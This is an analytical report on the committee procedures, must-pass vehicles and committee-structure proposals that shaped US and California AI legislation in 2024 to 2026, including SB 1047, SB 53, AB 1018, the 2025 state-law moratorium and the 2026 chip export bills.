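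The Appropriations committees put costly bills on a list called the suspense file. Twice a year, they decide all the bills on the list in a single day. The threshold is $50,000 in the Senate and $150,000 in the Assembly. Since $150,000 is roughly the cost of one state employee, almost any bill that gives an agency substantial work will cross it.

The process originally had a sensible purpose, because a legislature that approves spending bills one at a time can't weigh them against each other. But it is also convenient for killing controversial bills. According to CalMatters (2026), legislators settle the results in secret beforehand, then announce them rapidly at the public hearing. LAist watched the earlier step, in which committees move bills onto the list. The Senate committee dealt with 33 bills in 24 minutes without debate, and the Assembly committee dealt with 82 in less than two minutes.

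In May 2026, the Senate committee held 90 of 332 bills and the Assembly committee held 169 of 637, about 27 percent each. In August, the two committees considered 854 bills and again held about a quarter, according to the *Legislative Update* (2026) from CSAC, the association of California counties. The share was higher in August 2024, when CalMatters counted more than 270 bills blocked out of 830. One of them would have stopped police from arresting people based solely on a facial-recognition match.

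A policy committee approved SB 1248, a 2026 bill on state agencies' use of automated decision systems, 9–0 on April 20. Senate Appropriations voted 7–0 on May 4 to place it on the suspense file, then killed it on May 14 by holding it in committee. LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026) lists no votes against the bill at any of these steps and no roll call for the decision to hold it.

The committees publish little about why they decide as they do. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) describes each amendment in a phrase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists only each bill's number, author and result. The August list shows that the Senate committee held AB 412, on AI developers' use of copyrighted training material, and AB 2545, which would have set up an expert panel to measure AI's effect on workers.

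The fate of AB 2545 shows that proposing a study is not always the safe option for sponsors. In the same hearings, the committees released four bills that put duties on employers, covering workplace surveillance, automated decisions about staff, notice of layoffs caused by AI, and notice to public employees when AI takes on their tasks. CSAC opposed all four, at least as written, and supported AB 2545's panel. Fiscal committees count state spending, so a panel can look expensive while a rule that costs private companies far more looks cheap. Five bills are too few to prove that the committees reasoned this way, and strong union backing may also have helped the employer bills.

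### SB 1047, committee by committee

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and certify their compliance to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

| Stage in 2024 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Senate Judiciary, April 2 | Approved |
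| Senate Governmental Organization, April 23 | Approved |
| Senate Appropriations, May 16 | Released from suspense |
| Senate floor, May 21 | Passed 32–1 |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, June 18 | Approved |
| Assembly Judiciary, July 2 | Approved |
| Assembly Appropriations, August 15 | Released from suspense with major amendments |
| Assembly floor, August 28 | Passed 48–16, after which the Senate accepted the changes |
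| Governor Gavin Newsom, September 29 | Vetoed |

The referrals match the bill's contents. Judiciary committees examined the attorney general's power to sue, and Governmental Organization was a natural choice because the bill set up a state office. None of the policy committees stopped the bill. Wiener amended it along the way, in part by limiting it to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

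The largest cuts came in Assembly Appropriations, the last committee of the six:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, took over some of its work, overseen by a board.
- Developers who lied to the state would face civil penalties instead of prosecution for perjury.
- The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties for careless safety practices before any harm or imminent threat. He could still ask a court to order a company to stop.
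- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, a lower and more familiar standard than the "reasonable assurance" in the earlier text.
- Someone who spent less than $10 million modifying another company's model would not take on the developer's duties.

Only the first of these has much to do with the state's budget. The rest are questions of liability that two judiciary committees had already considered. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated, had asked for several of the changes in a July letter, and Wiener accepted them to answer the industry's objections. The suspense process let him settle a negotiation, but its deadline strengthened his opponents' bargaining position. An author whose bill is on suspense in mid-August has little leverage, since refusing changes may mean losing the whole bill. The committee can also amend a bill without the author's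 consent.

Despite the concessions, Newsom did not sign the bill. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in a high-risk setting, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The size and cost criteria were basic to the bill's design. They had been there since February, and no committee had changed them. A sponsor could have learned more from a frank conversation with the governor's office in March than from all six committee votes.

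### SB 53 and AB 1018

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener already had a small bill on whistleblowers and public computing, SB 53, moving through the legislature, and in July he added similar requirements to it. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

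SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Wiener kept some of SB 1047's aims but dropped its liability for developers who fail to take care. He also dropped the independent audits proposed in the July text of SB 53.

SB 53 was easier to get through a fiscal committee because it used existing state offices and its duties fell on a handful of companies. But SB 1047 also got through both fiscal committees, so Newsom's agreement, not these features, can explain why only SB 53 became law.

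Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1018 to regulate automated decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. The bill would have required developers to test their systems for bias and let people affected by a decision correct errors and appeal. Its duties would have applied to a large share of California's employers, landlords and hospitals, as well as its public agencies.

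AB 1018 was Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's third attempt at an AI anti-discrimination law. Assembly Appropriations held AB 331 on suspense in 2023. In 2024, Senate Appropriations narrowed AB 2930 to employment decisions, and she set it aside at the end of the session. AB 1018 did better at first, passing the Assembly 50–16, Senate Judiciary 11–2 and Senate Appropriations 5–2 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 1018*, 2025). On September 12, 2025, in the session's final hours, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. LAist reported that this would allow time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, while Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay to the industry's objections. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Bauer-Kahan denied that the pause was a retreat.

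The bill then spent most of a year on the Senate's inactive file, a list of bills that nobody is asking to bring to a vote. Bauer-Kahan revived it on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended. The new text was much narrower, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, mentions an exemption tied to the federal health-privacy law.

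FastDemocracy (2026) records another amendment on August 28, which left little time to pass the bill. California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the Senate could not have voted until August 31, the last day to pass bills. The Assembly would then have had to accept the Senate's changes by midnight. The last recorded action was on August 30, and the bill died without a Senate vote.

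AB 1018 failed on the floor of the second chamber after every committee that heard it had approved it. Its author lacked either votes or time, and without a roll call it is impossible to say which. Judged only by committee votes, it would look like one of the most successful AI bills in the country.

### Florida: one chamber says yes twice

A second chamber can stop a bill simply by never taking it up. Florida's SB 482 contained Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights". Its main provisions would have given parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots, AI programs designed to act as a friend or partner. Senator Tom Leek sponsored the bill, and Representative Alex Rizo filed a House companion, HB 1395. All three are Republicans, and their party controlled both chambers.

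The Senate Appropriations Committee approved SB 482 by 18–0 on February 18, 2026, and the Senate passed it 35–2 on March 4. By then, Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House after state's senate* (2026) had reported opposition in the House. Speaker Daniel Perez thought the federal government should handle the issue (WUSF, 2026), and he told reporters that the House would not bring up a bill that hadn't moved there (States Newsroom). The bill "Died in Messages" on March 13, meaning that the House had received it but never acted on it (Florida Senate, 2026).

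The North Dakota table lists Florida as a state where every bill gets a hearing, based on a House staff member's description of the standard process. A hearing requirement could not have helped SB 482 because the House never sent it to a committee.

DeSantis tried again in a special session in April. The Senate passed a new version, SB 2, almost unanimously on April 28. Perez refused to take it up because nobody had filed a House bill before the session began. BillSponsor's *Florida Senate Bill 2* (2026) shows that the House sent SB 2 to a subcommittee that day and that it died there the next day.

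The White House contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*. That fits the Trump administration's general opposition to state AI laws and Perez's own explanation. The contact may not have been decisive, because *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) describes a House that was already resisting the governor, which gave Perez a separate reason to reject the bill. Either way, HB 1395's lack of progress in the House in February was a better sign of the legislation's prospects than the 18–0 vote in the Senate, which had never been the obstacle.

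### Signs that a bill is being stopped, and what a sponsor can do

No sign is conclusive, since a bill may be late just because a committee is busy. These signs appeared in the bills above.

| Sign | Example | A useful response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The companion bill has no hearing date | Florida HB 1395 | Ask the other chamber's leader what he wants before spending more weeks in the friendly chamber |
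| Unanimous votes, then a transfer to a fiscal committee | California SB 1248 | Offer cuts before the decision day |
| A leader says that Congress should decide | Florida SB 482 | Narrow the bill to subjects that the White House would leave to the states |
| The author postpones the bill and talks don't produce a text | California AB 1018 | Settle the text months before the deadline |
| The governor's office raises no specific objection | California SB 1047 | Ask for one in writing |

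The obvious way to answer a fiscal committee is to cut the bill's cost. A sponsor can ask the committee's staff which clause produces most of the estimate, then delete a study, delay a starting date or have companies publish documents instead of filing them with an agency. If the revised bill costs less than the threshold and the chair still won't release it, the objection wasn't about money, and the sponsor should find out who is objecting.

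Changing the enforcing agency also saves money, and SB 53 is the best example, but the new agency has less expertise. An emergency office can receive incident reports from AI companies on its first day, but it may not have anyone who can assess them.

Fees can cover an agency's expenses, as the FRONTIER Act's registration fee would, but they can also create new obstacles for a bill. In New Hampshire, a bill that affects fees goes to the Ways and Means Committee after the House approves it. In California, a charge that counts as a tax needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and a company that opposes a fee will probably argue that it is a tax.

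Negotiating amendments works best when it starts early and includes whoever has the final power to block the bill. Wiener's August concessions got him a floor vote but removed much of his bill's enforcement. A year later, he negotiated over a text that already followed the recommendations of the governor's advisers, and it became law.

Sponsors can usually reintroduce a bill, and a delayed bill sometimes advances later. In 2025, California legislators put off AB 1405, which would require independent AI auditors to register with the state, as LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI manipulated prices* reported. The bill got off the suspense file in August 2026. But some legislatures limit reintroduction. Colorado members can introduce only five bills a session without special permission, so repeating one uses a fifth of a sponsor's allowance. New Hampshire's House bars second-year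 bills that resemble one it voted down in the first year. A sponsor there who expects to lose may do better to have the committee retain the bill, which keeps it alive until the next session.

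## Moving AI provisions through other bills and other branches

When a bill is likely to die in committee, its sponsor can try to add the text to a must-pass bill, one that leaders won't let fail. In 2025, Republicans who wanted federal law to override state AI laws tried this with a budget bill and then with the annual defence bill, and failed both times. President Trump then issued an executive order on the subject. In December 2026, three bills on AI chip exports were close to becoming law as part of the next defence bill. They had reached that point only after the chair of the Senate committee with jurisdiction over them agreed.

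### What each route demands

Budget reconciliation is a special procedure for changing taxes and spending. Congress passes a budget resolution that gives certain committees financial targets, and each of them writes its part of one large bill. The Senate limits debate on that bill to 20 hours, so senators cannot filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it without votes from the minority party. The majority party can rarely use the procedure more than once or twice in a two-year Congress.

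The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, keeps non-budgetary provisions out of reconciliation bills. A provision breaks the rule if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or if the change is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. It also breaks the rule if it falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it. Any senator can object, and the presiding officer normally rules as the Senate parliamentarian advises. Supporters need 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks the rule. Otherwise it is removed and the rest of the bill goes ahead.

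The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, sets policy for the Pentagon. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. The bill has no equivalent of the Byrd rule, but it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some support from the minority. The leaders of the two armed services committees often settle the final text in private, and both chambers then vote on it as a whole. By custom, the negotiators get the agreement of the committee responsible for a subject before adding provisions on it.

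Spending bills fund agencies, usually for one year. House rules forbid using these bills to make most changes to other laws, although leaders often waive the rules for year-end packages. In 2018, Senate sponsors of autonomous-vehicle legislation tried to attach it to a spending package and failed. It is easier to add a sentence that bars an agency from spending money on a particular activity. An opponent of an AI regulation could use such a sentence to stop enforcement, but would have to get it passed again the next year.

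An executive order needs no vote in Congress. The President can direct federal agencies to use powers they already have, but an order can't create a federal crime or cancel a state law. The next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI.

### The state-law moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to the tax and spending bill that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". It would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly with AI. This funding gave the section some connection to the budget, though the moratorium would have mattered far more.

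The committee approved its part of the bill on May 14, and no other House committee had to approve the moratorium. That September, Michael Baumgartner proposed a five-year version as one section of H.R. 5388, and the House referred his bill to twelve committees.

On May 22, the House passed the budget bill 215–214, with no separate vote on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, wrote in June that she hadn't known about the section and would have opposed the bill because of it. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill. This is good evidence that putting the moratorium in the budget bill reduced scrutiny, because it took up about two of the bill's more than a thousand pages.

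A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed the Byrd rule in the Senate. On June 5, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, released a version that made the ban a condition of federal funding. States could use a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they agreed not to regulate AI for ten years, The Texas Tribune reported while the parliamentarian was reviewing the text.

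The rewrite started a new dispute over how much money was at stake, because the fund was part of the federal broadband programme. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, argued that a loophole put all $42 billion of broadband funding at risk, not just the $500 million in the new fund. She accused the sponsors of making states choose between protecting consumers and connecting rural communities. In an ordinary bill, Cruz would have had no reason to involve rural internet service in a dispute about AI.

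The condition also gave some Republicans a local reason to object. Texas had just enacted its own AI law, HB 149, and stood to lose money because of it. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, worried about the effect on that law but also doubted that Congress could write rules that kept up with the technology. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called the provision "federal overreach" and warned that it would stop Texas from enforcing its law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

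The Texas Tribune named Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the strongest opponents of the moratorium. Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats, counting the independents who sit with them, also seemed ready to vote against it. If all 47 did, the four Republicans would give them a majority of 51. Republicans could pass the bill without Democrats under this procedure, but Democrats and a few Republicans could also use it to remove part of the bill.

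| Version | What states would have faced | What shaped the text | Who could object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House, May | A ban on enforcing most AI laws for ten years | The House could pass the bill with Republican votes alone | Committee members at the markup. Other members could only vote against the whole bill |
| Senate Commerce, June 5 | Loss of money for states that regulated AI in the next ten years | The Byrd rule | Any senator, under the Byrd rule or by amendment |
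| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 29 | A five-year condition, with exceptions | The need for Republican votes | Any senator, by amendment |

In the last version, Cruz and Blackburn cut the period to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's safety online and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations. But the exemption didn't apply to laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics thought this condition would remove most of the exemption. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day.

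When the 20 hours of debate on a reconciliation bill run out, senators can still demand votes on amendments, one after another. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium on July 4.

Far fewer than 99 senators probably opposed preemption in principle, although the 99–1 vote is often cited as proof of overwhelming opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. By then the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. The vote shows that the provision was no longer worth defending in that bill.

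### Another attempt in the defence bill

Supporters tried again that autumn. Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, reported on December 1 that the White House and its allies were pushing to block state AI laws through the defence bill. Negotiators no longer had to invent a connection to federal money, so they could return to a direct ban. But the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, so many of the senators who had just voted against the moratorium would have to accept something close to it.

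The armed services leaders left preemption of state AI laws out of the defense bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that its supporters were "looking at other places" to pass it (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Other Republicans had opposed including it, and the armed services committees had reason to agree with them. The committees had no jurisdiction over state consumer law, and the dispute could have lost them votes for a bill they have to pass every year.

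Opponents had the easier job in both attempts because they could remove preemption without defeating the budget or the defence bill, and without proposing a federal standard to replace state laws.

### The executive order of December 11, 2025

Nine days after Scalise's remark, Trump signed an order that moved the dispute to federal agencies and the courts. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example by arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws it considered too burdensome. It also told the department to make states with such laws ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.

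The broadband condition resembled the one senators had removed in July, but its legal basis was weaker. Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but an agency needs authority from an existing statute to add its own. A state that sued could point out that Congress had considered a similar condition and rejected it. Supporters of the order could reply that the Commerce Department already has some discretion over how states use the money.

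The order also directed White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. This led to the March 2026 framework, which House leaders promised to act on, and to a year of bills that did not reach the floor. The executive route therefore returned preemption to the committees.

The order put pressure on the states, although its effect is hard to measure. It singled out Colorado's 2024 AI act for criticism, and Colorado replaced the act five months later, but the governor and business groups there had wanted changes since 2024. The White House contacted the Florida House Speaker's office about opposing the governor's AI bill, but the House was already resisting the governor. Connecticut still enacted its law in June 2026. These cases suggest that the order strengthened existing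 opponents of state rules more than it changed minds. State AI laws remained in force unless a court blocked them or a legislature changed them.

### Chip export controls in the 2026 defence bill

The fight over chips started with a defeat. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, backed the Gain AI Act, which would have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips, led a lobbying effort against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In 2026, supporters came back with three bills, which Faisal describes:

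- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to set rules for tracking the location of advanced AI chips after export, or for monitoring inventories of them, so that officials could find smuggled ones.
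- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, mainly from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

Export controls belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. By mid-July, House Foreign Affairs had approved versions of all three bills with bipartisan support. According to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), they would be included in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together for the floor. Banks sits on both Armed Services and Banking, and he worked with Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on Banking. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

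The House passed its own defence bill that month without the chip provisions. The vote was 216–212, mostly along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). If two members had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. Such a narrow margin makes leaders wary of adding anything that might lose them votes.

The full Senate was slower. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. Opponents used the delay to argue against the chip provisions. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued that they would harm the American AI chip industry.

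Party leaders in both chambers agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill, which avoided a separate floor vote on each. Supporters still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs Senate Banking, whom Faisal describes as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Scott first signalled his support on December 3. That was twenty weeks after the report on the manager's amendment.

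The Business Times attributes the late momentum to a Senate hearing that week, where senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China. The hearing probably made it harder to remove the provisions, but it can't explain Scott's decision, because he signed off before it began. Nvidia's opposition had also softened. At the hearing, Banks asked Huang why he now supported legislation the company had spent $5 million lobbying against a year earlier.

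The House's final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated December 8. Its nine divisions include a State Department authorization, a water projects act and the Fix Our Forests Act, so the chip bills were far from the only legislation added to it. The highway bill that contains the framework for autonomous trucks is not among the named divisions. On December 9, The Business Times reported that the three chip bills were in the final text and that Congress was on track to pass the act within days.

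### An antitrust exemption and limits on military AI

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. AI companies that want to warn each other about a dangerous model, or to delay releasing one, may worry that a court would treat their cooperation as collusion. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that this fear already deters useful work. Its example concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Companies can ask federal officials for an opinion in advance, but an answer often takes months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which some leading developers share information, has no start-up members.

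Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in 2026, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Separately, Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on July 23 to settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. The Senate referred the bill to Judiciary (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). The same sort of exemption could go through Judiciary, where antitrust specialists would examine it, or through the defence bill, where the negotiators' main interest is the military.

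An amendment by Representative Bob Latta, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would make companies tell the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission which security risk they were responding to and how far the proposed restriction would go. It treats the antitrust exemption as an affirmative defence, so a company would have to raise it after being sued. An overly broad exemption could let the largest developers agree to slow a competitor's product in the name of safety, while an overly narrow one might not reassure their lawyers. A trade association quoted in a July release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) praised the Schiff–Banks bill for encouraging cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control while keeping antitrust protections, but its members would benefit from the bill, so its praise isn't strong evidence that the bill gets this balance right.

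Press accounts of the December defence text concentrate on chips and don't mention the exemption, which leaves its fate uncertain.

The defence bill is the ordinary route for military AI rules. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported in March that Senate Democrats saw that year's bill as the right place for such limits, after a dispute between the Trump administration and the AI company Anthropic. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would have required commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also have essentially banned using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to track or profile people in the United States. Because the committee has jurisdiction over the Pentagon and wrote these limits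 into its own bill, the sponsors didn't need another chair's permission.

### When the shortcut works

The clearest success came before any of these fights, when Congress added the National AI Initiative Act to the defence bill in 2020. The act came from Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its top Republican. It created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, supported research institutes and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

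Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI research. He objected to renaming military bases that honoured Confederate officers, and he wanted the bill to repeal the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what users post. Congress overrode the veto, 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate, and the AI provisions became law with the rest of the bill on January 1, 2021, without a campaign of their own.

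But hardly anyone wanted the Initiative Act removed, because it placed no duties on companies and took no powers from the states. The chip bills are a better test of whether the defence bill can carry a provision that powerful companies dislike.

| Measure | Vehicle | Main backers | Main obstacle | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Initiative Act | Defence bill, 2020 | Leaders of House Science from both parties | A veto unrelated to AI | Law since January 2021 |
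| State-law moratorium | Budget bill, 2025 | Republican leaders of both commerce committees | Democrats and several Republicans | Removed 99–1 |
| Preemption | Defence bill, 2025 | White House, Scalise | Members of both parties | Left out |
| Gain AI Act | Defence bill, 2025 | Banks | Nvidia, White House | Dropped |
| Three chip bills | Defence bill, 2026 | Banks, Warren, House Foreign Affairs | Scott's approval, until December 3 | In the House's final text |
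| Antitrust exemption | Defence bill, 2026 | A group of senators | Negotiations over the bill | Uncertain |

The commerce chairs wrote the moratorium and it still failed, so the approval of the right chair isn't enough. The Initiative Act and the 2026 chip bills also had leading supporters in both parties. That support would have helped them as separate bills too, and six measures are too few to show how much being attached to a larger bill improved their chances.

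Attaching AI provisions to a larger bill saves time. The chip bills needed neither their own Senate debate nor 60 votes each. By contrast, at the end of September 2026, senators negotiating a separate AI safety bill didn't know whether they could even introduce one before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A large bill also lets negotiators trade. Members who care little about chips may accept the controls to get a water project or a military pay rise, and sponsors can soften one clause to keep the whole package together. In the talks over the MATCH Act, for example, negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission.

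That change also shows the drawback of moving AI provisions through other bills. Negotiators made it privately, and most members could then only accept or reject the whole defence bill. A public markup might have produced the same compromise, but it would have left a record of who asked for it and why. Greene's complaint about the moratorium was similar. A provision that members haven't read can pass quickly, but its supporters can't count on those members to defend it later.

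A sponsor planning to use a must-pass bill can reduce these risks by going through committee first. House Foreign Affairs approved the chip bills before July, so negotiators had a text that a committee with jurisdiction had already examined. The sponsor should also consult the chair of the equivalent committee in the other chamber early, since a chair who feels bypassed can hold out until the last week of negotiations. For reconciliation, the sponsor should also test the text privately with the Senate parliamentarian's office before anyone announces it. If the policy makes sense only as a condition on unrelated money, the sponsor should expect opposition from those with a stake in that money.

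## Choosing between existing committees, a joint committee and a new AI committee

The chip bills of 2026 had supporters in both chambers and a place in the defence bill, but they still had to wait for the chair of the Senate Banking Committee. That autumn, several Democratic senators proposed a separate committee for AI. It could weaken existing chairs' control over AI only if it had the power to send bills to the floor, which none of the senators clearly asked for.

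### The proposals of autumn 2026

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona made the most detailed request. He wrote to John Thune and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority and minority leaders, after a researcher left the AI company Anthropic warning of an industry-wide rush to build systems that can improve themselves. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he wanted a select committee, a panel created for one subject, to start work with the new Congress in January 2027. Both parties would share its leadership and seats, and it would have subpoena power and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations". He followed the letter with a resolution to create the committee.

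Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico backed a Senate select committee on AI on September 29 because he thought Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). By late November, Gallego was presenting a single select committee as a way to speed up technology legislation (Focal News, *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests*, 2026).

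After the midterm elections, the question became part of a leadership contest when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for majority leader and made AI a central issue. "The Senate moves like a glacier," he told reporters on November 19, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026). He also wanted to change the chamber's procedures so that companies could not indefinitely delay bills they disliked.

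The same day, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a plan they could start on day one. In his letter (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he suggested a select committee to "complement the work of our other relevant committees" and keep constant attention on AI. He added that it would position Democrats as the party Americans trust on the subject. That purpose is hard to reconcile with Gallego's, since Republicans have little reason to share the leadership of a committee designed to improve the Democrats' reputation.

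Van Hollen responded to Hickenlooper by proposing a joint committee, with members from both the House and the Senate. He reasoned that AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). The joint committee would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation, while the existing committees would strengthen their oversight of AI companies. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress until 1995.

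| Senator | Arrangement | Main tasks | Role left to existing committees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallego | Senate select committee led by both parties | Hearings, subpoenas, recommendations for legislation | Not specified in his announcement |
| Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | Keeping up with the technology and drawing attention to it | The new committee would complement them |
| Van Hollen | Joint committee of both chambers | Developing legislation, hearing experts | More oversight |
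| Schumer | Existing committees | An agenda prepared with incoming chairs | They would write the bills |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, wanted a joint select committee on AI, with members from both chambers. The full title of its paper, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, links the proposal to one danger, AI systems that carry out AI research themselves.

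Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that moving the issue "makes no sense". He was defending his own committee's territory, though he would soon lose the chair because Republicans were about to lose the majority. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, reasonably asked for specifics. A senator can't judge whether to give up part of a committee's work without knowing which bills would move, and that isn't clear from the published proposals.

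The Senate Democrats' leadership vote on December 1 is a poor measure of support for a joint committee. They chose Schumer over Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12, according to Senate sources quoted by Lee (2026) in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*. The ballot was secret (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Peter Welch of Vermont said he voted for Van Hollen in response to constituents who wanted change, and Edward Markey of Massachusetts wanted the party to have a choice.

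The result makes the existing committees the most likely place for AI bills in 2027. A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that Schumer had spent months working with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, to "hit the ground running" in January. Schumer could still agree to a select committee too, and Hickenlooper's version would take little power from the chairs.

### Hearings, subpoenas and bills

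A committee gets its powers from the resolution or law that creates it, so the word "select" or "joint" in its name is a poor guide to what it can do.

| Committee | Hold hearings | Issue subpoenas | Report bills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis, 2019–2023 | Yes | No | No |
| House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, 2007–2011 | Yes | Yes | No |
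| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, since 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any of these committees could invite witnesses and put their answers on the public record, but a witness can decline or send a vice-president with prepared remarks instead.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In an AI inquiry, it could reach a company's unpublished safety tests, or emails about whether to delay a model. Subpoena power matters most to a party that lacks it, but Democrats will gain it in existing committees when they take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists investigations that members had already announced, including one into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. A select committee would therefore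 not give Democrats a new power, though it could spare companies from answering several committees about the same documents.

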